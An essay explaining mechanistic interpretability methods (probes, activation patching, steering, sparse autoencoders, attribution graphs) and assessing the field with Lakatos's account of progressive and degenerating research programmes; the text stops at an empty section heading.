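# Is mechanistic interpretability a progressing research programme for AI safety?

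## What mechanistic interpretability studies and the tools it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts and steps that produce its behaviour. Engineers design how a network learns, but they don't write the rules it ends up with, and those rules are hard to work out from the trained network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. Other interpretability research focuses less on a network's internals, for instance by scoring how much each word of the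 input contributed to an output. Most current mechanistic work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and many researchers in the field hope it will make those systems safer.

### Inside a language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model continued with "Austin". A person would reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A typical question in mechanistic interpretability is whether the network also takes two steps or has memorised a similar sentence.

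A language model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020). Each layer has two sublayers. One, attention, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so information about "Dallas" can reach the position of "is", where the model predicts the next word. The other, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero.

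The weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular prompt, so replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt changes them.

Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its own output to it, a rule that Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write as

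h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the vector at one token position after layer l, a(l) is the output of attention and f(l) the output of the MLP. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and later layers pick up from it what earlier layers put in. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "is" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Austin" comes out on top. If the computation really does pass through Texas, then something that stands for Texas ought to be present somewhere between the first layer and the last.

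### Concepts as directions

Researchers usually adopt the working assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space with one axis for each number in the activation vector. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) calls this the linear representation hypothesis and adopts it.

This invented example uses vectors of three numbers, whereas a real model's have hundreds or many thousands. Suppose the direction for Texas is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction for California is (0.8, −0.6, 0), and the direction for "capital city" is (0, 0, 1). Suppose also that at some layer the residual stream holds (3, 4, 1) for the Dallas prompt. A researcher can measure how strongly this vector represents Texas by multiplying it by the Texas direction entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0 = 5. The same calculation for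 California gives 0. If the vector for the Oakland prompt is (4, −3, 1), the result is 0 for Texas and 5 for California. The result for "capital city" is 1 in both prompts. A researcher who looked only at the first number in each vector would learn little, because it is nearly the same in both prompts (3 and 4) and the concept is represented by a combination of numbers.

Researchers call a property that the network represents in this way a feature, though they disagree about the exact definition, and Lindsey and colleagues concede that their own notion "remains fuzzy". Researchers look for directions partly because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This may happen because networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

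### The tools

The simplest tool is a search for top-activating examples. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records how strongly one neuron or direction activates at each token, and lists the passages where it activates most. The researcher then labels the neuron or direction with whatever those passages have in common. For one feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest passages were essentially all about the Golden Gate Bridge, while passages with weaker activation included other bridges and tourist attractions. How much agreement a label needs is a matter of convention. Rai and colleagues cite a 2022 study whose raters called a neuron interpretable if a single rule covered at least 80% of its strongest activations.

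Language models now do some of this labelling. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, had a model write a description of each feature from sample passages and then use the description to predict the feature's activations on other text. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A feature described as firing on the letter "W" and words that begin with it scored 0.55, while one described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means that the description did not help predict the activations. Even a good label of this sort describes only what activates the feature, not what the network does with it afterwards.

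To find that out, researchers interfere with the network. In ablation, they set a component's activation to zero or to an average value and compare the output before and after. If the score for "Austin" falls sharply, the component was necessary for the answer, at least on this prompt. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a feature that fires on apostrophes, this mainly lowered the score for the token "s", which is about what one would expect because "s" often follows an apostrophe.

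Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define activation patching as overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input. For the Dallas prompt, a researcher could save the vector at one layer and position of the Oakland run, insert it at the same place in the Dallas run, and see whether the answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, built a browser tool that lets non-experts try this. In their demonstration, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". After the user drags in the layer-20 vector from the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris".

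A patching experiment usually produces a set of numbers, one for each layer and position, that give the change in the probability or score of an answer. Where the change is large, the researcher concludes that the patched activation carried enough of the difference between the two prompts to alter the result. Both techniques can mislead if the inserted values never occur in normal use, because the output may then degrade simply because the values are unusual. In an example from Rai and colleagues, a component's activations lie around the edge of a circle, so their average lies at the centre, where there are no real activations. Values saved from another real prompt avoid this particular problem.

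A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a chosen property. Someone might collect a few thousand sentences, half of them about places in Texas, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to find weights that separate the two halves. In the invented example, the weights might be close to (0.6, 0.8, 0), with any score above 2.5 counting as Texas. The probe then scores each new input, and the researcher measures its accuracy on sentences held back from training. Probing is older than most of the other techniques here. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces it to work on word vectors from 2015. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version for the layers of a deep network and reported that classes become steadily easier to separate in deeper layers.

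High accuracy shows that the information is present and that a simple formula can extract it. The network may still not use that information, since a probe detects only a correlation. A correlation may be enough for an alarm that goes off when a property is present, but it is only a first step towards understanding the mechanism.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction. Subtracting five times the Texas direction from the Dallas vector (3, 4, 1) and adding five times the California direction gives (4, −3, 1), the Oakland vector. Lindsey and colleagues did a similar experiment on a real model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed a group of Texas features and activated a group of California features, the model answered "Sacramento". When steering changes the text a model produces, researchers conclude that the direction has a causal influence at that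 place in the network.

The location of an intervention can matter a great deal. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line that ended in "rabbit". The same researchers found that features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Steering those features changed the last word only when they steered at the line break. They also report that some swaps needed a much stronger intervention than others, mostly when the replacement for Texas was not a US state. A strong intervention is weaker evidence, because it can change the output without revealing much about what the network normally does.

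Probes, and most steering, require someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidate concepts instead. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

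loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy its input without learning informative features, since it has more features than the vector has numbers. The directions must also have a fixed length, or the penalty must account for their length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and stretching every direction to match, without making the features any sparser.

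The vector (3, 4, 1) shows the trade-off. With Texas at strength 5 and "capital city" at strength 1, the copy is perfect, so the loss is 6λ. With Texas alone, the copy is (3, 4, 0), the error is 1 and the loss is 1 + 5λ. If λ is 0.5, keeping both features gives the lower loss, 3 against 3.5. If λ is 2, dropping "capital city" gives the lower loss, 11 against 12, and the description omits a small but real part of the activation. Reducing Texas from 5 to 4 lowers the loss further, to 10, so the penalty also understates the strength of the features that remain. Later designs try to correct this.

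The method produces a dictionary of features and, for every token, a short list of the active features with their strengths. Researchers label the features from their top-activating examples and check some of them by steering. They conclude that the activation is approximately a sum of the labelled features, though the approximation can be loose. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

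Attribution graphs are meant to show how the features in a dictionary affect one another, which the dictionary alone does not show. They do this by tracing a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a substitute for the model's MLP sublayers, made of sparse features that approximately reproduce the MLP outputs. Then, for a single prompt, they calculate each active feature's contribution to each later one by multiplying the earlier feature's strength by the weight that connects them. The resulting graph, with features as nodes and contributions as arrows, is far too large to read, so they prune the minor nodes. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

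On the Dallas prompt, the graph has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to features that promote the word "Austin", and a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "Austin". So the model seems to use both two steps and one. But the graph describes the substitute model, so it provides only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested their hypothesis by suppressing the Dallas features in Claude itself. The Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals.

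The method has large gaps. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why information moved from one word to another, and its inventors report that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a joint post on the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a replication that found the same Texas step in Gemma 2, a small model from Google. They also note that a graph traces a single run, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but doesn't directly show how the model adds in general.

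### Who does the work

That post had authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode, the non-profit EleutherAI and the start-up Goodfire. The review by Sharkey and colleagues, which Apollo Research organised for the funder Schmidt Sciences, also had contributors from universities including MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tel Aviv. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from November 2026, has a mostly academic team led from Oxford. Anthropic's researchers can examine the internals of their employer's commercial models, but outsiders generally repeat such work on smaller models whose weights anyone can download. When Anthropic's researchers published the features they found in Claude 3 Sonnet, they withheld even the model's size for competitive and safety reasons.

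Visitors to Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs by the time of the joint post, and a single dictionary can hold tens of millions of features. These counts measure activity, and a field can be very active without making progress, so we need another way to judge whether this research is progressing. Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability "a pre-paradigmatic field still in search of the right abstractions".

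## How to tell a progressing research programme from a degenerating one

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, proposed a way to judge whether a line of research is making progress while its theories are still changing. His main paper on it appeared in a volume of debates, *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), and he published a second, *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, in 1971. Lakatos wanted to repair a rule proposed by Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could prove it false, and that scientists should reject the theory when one does. In practice, scientists often keep such theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of Copernicus, whose theory implies that the nearer stars should seem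 to shift slightly as the earth moves around the sun. Astronomers held on to the theory for nearly three centuries before anyone detected the shift, in 1838. Under Popper's rule, they would have had to drop a theory that was right about the earth's motion.

### Hard core and protective belt

There is a logical reason why a failed prediction rarely settles matters. Worrall, in *Philosophy of Science*, credits it to Pierre Duhem, a French physicist who explained it in 1906. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation do not by themselves predict where a planet will appear in the sky. An astronomer also has to assume the planet's mass, the number and masses of the other bodies in the solar system, and how far the earth's atmosphere bends the light on its way to the telescope. If T is the theory, A₁ to Aₙ are these auxiliary assumptions, and O is the observation that should follow, then the reasoning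 is

(T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) implies O

If O is false, at least one of the statements in the brackets is false, but logic does not determine which. The astronomer can always keep T and change one of the others.

Lakatos thought that the members of a research programme decide not to give up certain assumptions, which he called the hard core, and that they are often right to do so. For Newton's followers, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, the members instead change the protective belt, a set of auxiliary hypotheses about matters such as the number of planets. Lakatos called the rule against blaming the core the negative heuristic.

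A programme also has a positive heuristic, a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt. Newton began with one point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun. His third law rules this out, because the planet must also pull on the sun, so in his next model both circled their common centre of gravity. Later models added more planets, gave the bodies size and spin, and let the planets pull on one another. Lakatos stresses that Newton made most of these changes before looking hard at the observations. The first models were plainly false, and Newton knew roughly what would replace them.

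Lakatos therefore judges a series of theories that share a hard core. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some unexpected fact that its predecessor did not. It is empirically progressive if observation also confirms some of those predictions. Lakatos calls a series progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. He requires new predictions at every step but confirmation only "every now and then".

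Lakatos puts two restrictions on what counts as progress. First, a predicted fact is new only if it was improbable, or even impossible, given what people knew before. Someone who has seen one white swan and predicts that the next will also be white has not predicted a new fact. Second, a programme does not progress by adding an unrelated claim that happens to be true. If a Newtonian added a correct theory of digestion to the law of gravitation, the combined theory would have more confirmed predictions, but it would not improve astronomy. Lakatos admitted that his definitions alone would count this as progress, and that he also needed to require the new part to connect with the old. He did not say exactly how close the connection must be.

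### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated orbit. Urbain Le Verrier, a French astronomer, kept Newton's laws and assumed that an unseen planet was causing the deviations. He used them to work out where the planet would have to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that spot.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit too. The orbit's perihelion, its nearest point to the sun, moves slowly around the sun, and it was moving faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. Later measurements put the excess at about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Le Verrier suggested that another unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, lay inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer soon claimed to have seen such a planet cross the sun, and it was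 named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, especially during eclipses, but never found it.

Le Verrier made essentially the same revision both times. Both revisions were theoretically progressive, since each predicted a body not yet known to exist, but only the first was empirically progressive. Nobody could have told from the reasoning alone which would succeed. Astronomers in 1859 had decent grounds for expecting Vulcan, because the same reasoning had led to the discovery of Neptune.

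After a failure like this, further excuses are easy to find. In a story Lakatos made up, a planet strays from its predicted orbit, and a physicist blames an unseen planet. When telescopes don't find that planet, the physicist blames a cloud of dust, and when a satellite doesn't detect the dust, the physicist blames a magnetic field. Each excuse can be tested, and confirming any of them would have been a triumph for Newton's theory. But if none is ever confirmed, the programme is degenerating, even though each step was reasonable.

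A programme can survive a few failed predictions, and Newton's had many successes to weigh against the failed prediction of Vulcan. Lakatos held that a programme gives way to a rival that explains its earlier successes and predicts new facts. On this view, Mercury's excess precession was one unsolved difficulty among many, and it looked like a refutation of Newton only once Einstein's theory explained it better. Whether scientists should always wait for a replacement is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lakatos seemed content for people to give up Marxism without one. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society, and when it came in Russia instead, they explained the discrepancy afterwards.

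### When a known fact counts as support

In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds from the general theory of relativity. According to the theory, a planet's perihelion advances in each orbit by an extra

6πGM / (c² a (1 − e²)) radians

where G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43. Physicists and astronomers had measured every quantity in the formula for other reasons, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

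The American astronomer Asaph Hall had reached the same 43 arcseconds in 1894 by changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016. Hall took that number from Mercury's orbit, and a different excess would have given a different exponent, so the fit is not evidence for the new law. The law had other consequences, including one for the Moon's orbit, and later calculations of the Moon's motion were evidence against the law.

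If a novel prediction must concern something that nobody yet knows, then Einstein's result is no better than Hall's, since astronomers had known about the excess for more than fifty years. Worrall, in a discussion of Darwinism and creationism, treats this as a clear problem for the rule that predictions count for more than explanations of known facts. The rule gives the wrong answer for Mercury, though it works well against a creationist who explains fossils by supposing that God drew pictures in the rocks.

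The usual fix is to ask how the theorist arrived at the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces this approach to Elie Zahar, who proposed in 1973 that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem the theory was meant to solve. For his main example, Mercury's orbit, Zahar argued that Einstein did not use the fact to construct general relativity, which is a slightly different condition. A physicist might set out to explain Mercury's orbit without using the figure of 43 arcseconds per century to construct the theory. Worrall developed this second condition, which philosophers call use-novelty. By that standard, Mercury's orbit supports general relativity but not Hall's law.

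Some philosophers doubt that prediction matters. John Maynard Keynes argued that how well evidence supports a theory doesn't depend on which came first. Patrick Maher answered with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, lists those results, and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another writes down all hundred results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. The two lists are identical, but most of us would trust the second person's hundredth prediction much more. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person must have some reliable method, while the first has given no sign of one. This seems to me the best reason to care about prediction, and it applies even more directly to research methods than to theories.

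Evidence can also support a claim that was built from it. Colin Howson imagined an urn that holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Suppose that someone draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, finds 620 black, and concludes that about 62% of the tickets are black. The draws strongly support this conclusion, but only because we already accept that the urn's contents are fixed and the draws are random. They give much less support to those assumptions. Hall's exponent was also a number fitted to data, but nobody had good independent reasons to accept the assumptions behind it.

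Jarrett Leplin objects that use-novelty makes a theory's standing depend on its inventor's private thoughts, which are often hard to recover. In the Mercury case, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated the planet's orbit in 1913 from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds, which Einstein later listed among his reasons for abandoning that version. So the figure of 43 didn't enter the final equations, but it may have helped him discard the earlier ones. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, notes that historians keep re-examining the famous examples without agreeing on whether scientists gave prediction special credit. Alan Musgrave proposed asking instead whether the best existing rival also implies the fact. Newton's theory did not imply the 43 arcseconds, so they count in favour of Einstein's theory whatever he was thinking.

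Interpretability researchers usually examine a network before they form a hypothesis about it, so they run into this problem constantly. If someone labels a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" after reading the passages that activate it most, those passages can't also test the label, but the effect of steering with the feature can, provided it played no part in choosing the label. If the researcher tries twenty layers and ten steering strengths and reports the one combination that worked, however, they have used the result to choose the hypothesis, much as Hall used Mercury's orbit to choose his exponent. A published paper may not state how many combinations were tried.

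### Feyerabend, Kuhn and Laudan

Paul Feyerabend thought that Lakatos's test had no practical force. In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, he argued that a programme which seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance. A good example, from Lakatos himself, is the atomic theory of heat, which lagged behind its rival for decades until it led in 1905 to an account of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Without a time limit, then, the test never requires scientists to abandon a programme. But Lakatos had asked Popper why scientists who may wait a certain time may not wait a little longer, and the same question applies to any limit set for Lakatos's own test.

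Lakatos answered in 1971 that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, so long as the scientist admits that its record is poor and that staying is a risk. With this concession, the test no longer determines what anyone should work on, and a determined optimist can always accept that the record is poor and continue. I think the test is still useful, because people who disagree about a programme's future can agree about its record to date. Funders also have to decide by a certain date whether to renew a grant, which supplies the time limit that Feyerabend found missing, although that limit may be a bad one for the science.

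A field can be scored while it is still young. Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, uses Lakatos's account to compare two positions on the foundations of quantum physics, one of them still badly incomplete, and argues that unfinished theories can be assessed too. Lakatos had assessed one himself, a chemist's claim of 1815 that all atomic weights are whole numbers, which progressed despite many measurements that contradicted it. But he also wanted scientists to shelter a young programme from a powerful rival for a while. Sienicki and Sienicki (2025), in *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics*, read Lakatos as allowing work on a programme before any decisive experiment if it unifies fields, produces new models or points towards new tests. This is a reason to be patient with a programme whose predictions have not yet been confirmed, but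 a poor excuse for one that makes no predictions.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian who made "paradigm" a common word for the shared framework within which scientists normally work, objected that Lakatos had not supplied rules at all. (Lindsey and colleagues borrow his term when they call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", and Lee Sharkey has told the field's history in Kuhn's terms.) In Lakatos and Musgrave, Kuhn wrote that Lakatos still had to specify criteria that scientists could use at the time, and not just in hindsight, to distinguish a degenerating programme from a progressive one. Otherwise he had only told them that they must decide. Kuhn saw some value even in that, because a group whose members feel obliged to ask whether their programme is progressing will behave differently from one whose members don't. Members will still apply shared values such as accuracy and simplicity in different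 ways, but Kuhn thought this was good, since the members of a group that might be wrong should not all make the same choice.

Kuhn is right that no formula can decide whether a programme is progressing. Someone has to judge whether a prediction was surprising, and whether a result confirms it or merely fails to contradict it. But we can often check from the record whether researchers stated a prediction before the experiment, what they changed when the prediction failed, and whether they compared their method with a simpler one. People can then at least agree on these facts, even if they weigh them differently.

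In *Progress and Its Problems*, the American philosopher Larry Laudan instead judges a research tradition, his rough counterpart of a research programme, by how effectively it solves problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Rationality* associates Lakatos with novel predictions, Laudan with solved problems and Kuhn with consensus. According to *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, a commentary on Laudan's book, he was discouraged by philosophers' failure to make sense of degrees of confirmation and closeness to the truth, and wanted something easier to compare. On his measure, solving an old problem counts as progress, and it doesn't matter much whether the solution also counts as a novel prediction.

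Laudan also separated accepting a theory from pursuing it. To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true, and to pursue it is to work on it. Lakatos had blurred the two by defining the rejection of a programme as a decision to stop working on it. Suppose one tradition has solved 40 problems, but only one in the past five years, while a younger rival has solved eight, six of them in the same period. It may make sense to rely on the first and work on the second. According to Laudan's rule, as stated in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt 1990), it is rational to pursue a tradition that has a higher rate of progress than any of its rivals. Von Eckardt, who had in mind the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing, criticises the rule. One obvious weakness is that rates are unreliable when the numbers are small, as they usually are for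 a young tradition.

The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a problem. For example, correcting the sparsity penalty's distortion of feature strengths solves a real problem, but only for people who use sparse autoencoders. A programme could spend years solving problems that its own tools had created, and a simple count of solved problems would show steady progress. Lakatos's demand for new facts is better at detecting this. Laudan's distinction between acceptance and pursuit is still worth keeping, because it lets us say that a method is promising but that nobody should depend on it yet.

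### Two assessments for a programme with a practical aim

Lakatos was thinking mostly of physics and chemistry. He thought that scientists in a strong programme choose problems according to its positive heuristic and give no special priority to "technologically urgent" ones. This suits planetary astronomy well enough, since Le Verrier's work did not have a safety goal. But a funder who supports mechanistic interpretability for the sake of safety wants it to make AI safer, and Lakatos's test does not measure whether it does.

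A research programme can make scientific progress without delivering practical benefits. Researchers might correctly predict how a model adds numbers, then how it plans a rhyme, then how it recalls a capital city, and still be unable to tell whether a model is concealing its aims. A method can also be useful before anyone understands why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and a probe can likewise be a useful alarm without explaining anything. So a programme with a practical aim needs separate assessments of its science and the benefits it has delivered.

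In the scientific assessment, mechanistic interpretability competes with other explanations of how networks work, while in the practical one it competes with any method that does the same job, including black-box methods that explain nothing. Suppose an interpretability tool catches 80% of the dangerous requests sent to a chatbot. That would be an impressive benefit if the best alternative caught 50%, but not if a simple text classifier caught 85% at a tenth of the cost. The tool might be scientifically interesting in either case.

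Keeping the assessments separate also prevents researchers from answering doubts about one by appealing to the other. A researcher asked why a promised benefit has not arrived can point to the scientific results, and one whose results are doubted can point to how much the benefit would matter. Either reply may be true without answering the question.

Lakatos's account, with the repairs above, comes down to four questions about a programme's record:

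1. Did it predict anything new?
2. Did observation or experiment confirm any of it?
3. Did its revisions add testable content?
4. Did it do better than rival methods?

For the first question, a prediction counts as new if nobody already knew the predicted fact, or if the researchers did not use that fact to build the hypothesis. The clearest evidence is a prediction written down before the experiment. Answering the second question requires results that could have contradicted the prediction, so a search that would find a plausible-looking feature for almost any concept confirms very little.

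The third question is what researchers do after a failure. Zahar distinguished three ways in which a revision can be ad hoc: it has no new consequences, nobody has confirmed any of its new consequences, or it does not fit the programme's own plan of development. The first is the most serious here. If researchers find that a feature labelled "Texas" also fires on passages about Oklahoma and rename it "Texas and nearby states", they have so far only accommodated the failure. The revision adds something testable if they also use the new label to predict that the feature will fire on passages about Louisiana, and then check.

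The fourth question applies to both assessments, but the rivals are different in each. The first three also apply to the practical assessment with little change, because a promised benefit is a prediction. For example, "This method will detect hidden goals that testers miss" can be tested if researchers specify which goals, which testers and by when. If they leave those details open, no later result can show that the prediction succeeded or failed.

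## The programme's core claims, its boundaries and the safety benefits it promised

The hard core of mechanistic interpretability, in Lakatos's sense, is easier to identify than that of Newton's programme, because some of the field's founders wrote down their basic claims at the start. In March 2020, *Zoom In*, by a group at OpenAI (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), made three claims about neural networks, modelled on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues called their own claims "deliberately speculative", and thought a strong claim worth stating even if it might turn out false.

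### The three claims of 2020

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. Olah and colleagues call this universality.

Olah and colleagues drew most of their evidence from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. One neuron detects cars, and its incoming weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The best-supported example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. In the most demanding one, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their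 understanding of the algorithm, and got a detector that behaved much like the original.

Olah and colleagues wrote that research on circuits could survive the failure of universality, but not of the other two claims. They also admitted that their evidence for universality was anecdotal, since they had seen a couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, recur in several image models. So universality was in the protective belt from the beginning, and researchers have since tested it. If it failed, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models and, in the essay's words, "hope they stop changing every year". That would be tolerable for a science but a serious problem for safety work, since companies now release new models every few weeks.

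The founders were also ready to revise their view of where features are located. One polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons make circuits hard to read, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues attributed these neurons to superposition, and they hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" the network into pure features. They had a good example in InceptionV1, which has a clean car detector in one layer and, in the next, spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Still, their response fits Lakatos's account of a hard core, because they took an awkward neuron as evidence against the idea that each neuron holds one feature, and not against the idea that there are features.

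Some members have since loosened the first claim further. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. It doesn't commit to any particular account of how a network represents features, so even the word "directions" is open to revision. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), by a group of philosophers and computer scientists in Copenhagen, describes features as a core working assumption of the field, though not a universal one. It adds that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the model and for the property of the input that it stands for. This ambiguity makes the programme's core harder to refute than it should be.

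The claims about features and circuits both also assume that people can understand what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state this assumption separately and call it the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form is that humans can understand most of what matters in the behaviour of systems like these. This would be false if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no human could grasp even with good explanations and plenty of time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field depends on the weak form, and say that a convincing disproof should make researchers reconsider what they work on. They offer no argument that it is true. They also don't define a key term in it, the "explanatory complexity class" of systems it covers, so nobody can test it yet.

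The programme's hard core is that networks compute with features, that weights connect those features into circuits, and that people can understand enough of both to explain what a network does. Its protective belt includes universality and the match between features and single neurons. For some researchers, it also includes the assumption that features are directions.

### What counts as an explanation

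When the essay *Zoom In* appeared, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger praised it for making claims specific and testable enough to build a field on. Olah and colleagues had proposed that claims about circuits should be falsifiable. Someone who understands a circuit, they wrote, should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi build that standard into a definition. An explanation belongs to mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

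- It is model-level: it concerns the network itself and not the product around it, which may add a search tool or several rounds of prompting.
- It is ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It is causal-mechanistic: it traces a chain of causes from input to output without unexplained gaps.
- It is falsifiable: it yields predictions that a test could contradict.

The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas fits the definition fairly well. It describes the network itself, refers to Texas features that researchers located, and predicts that replacing them with California features will produce "Sacramento". It meets the causal-chain requirement less well, because attribution graphs don't explain the attention patterns. Read strictly, the definition would exclude much of the field's best-known work.

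Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want the explanation to match the network's steps as well as its answers. Let sᵢ be the activations that an explanation implies at layer i, and xᵢ the model's actual activations there. The explanation is faithful over a chosen set of inputs to the extent that sᵢ is close to xᵢ at every layer. A list that pairs each city with its state capital would give the same answers as Haiku on many prompts, but it would not be faithful, because it has no Texas step.

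Falsifiable explanations do not make the programme's core falsifiable. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, describes two groups of researchers who explained how the same model performs the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they contradicted each other. At least one must be wrong, yet its failure would count only against the circuit it proposed, not against the claim that networks have circuits.

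The same paper proposes criteria for choosing between explanations, and one of them comes from Lakatos. The accuracy of an explanation E is P(x_T | E), the probability it gives to the data that researchers used to build it. Its fruitfulness is P(x_I | E), the probability it gives to data that they did not have at the time. Another criterion penalises patches. It scores an explanation by

log P(x_T | E) − k(E)

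where k(E) measures how complicated the explanation is. Suppose a researcher adds an exception that raises the first term by 2 and the complexity by 5. The score falls by 3, so the patch costs more than it explains. The result depends on how one measures complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that different measures can rank explanations differently.

### Is a large model too complex to explain?

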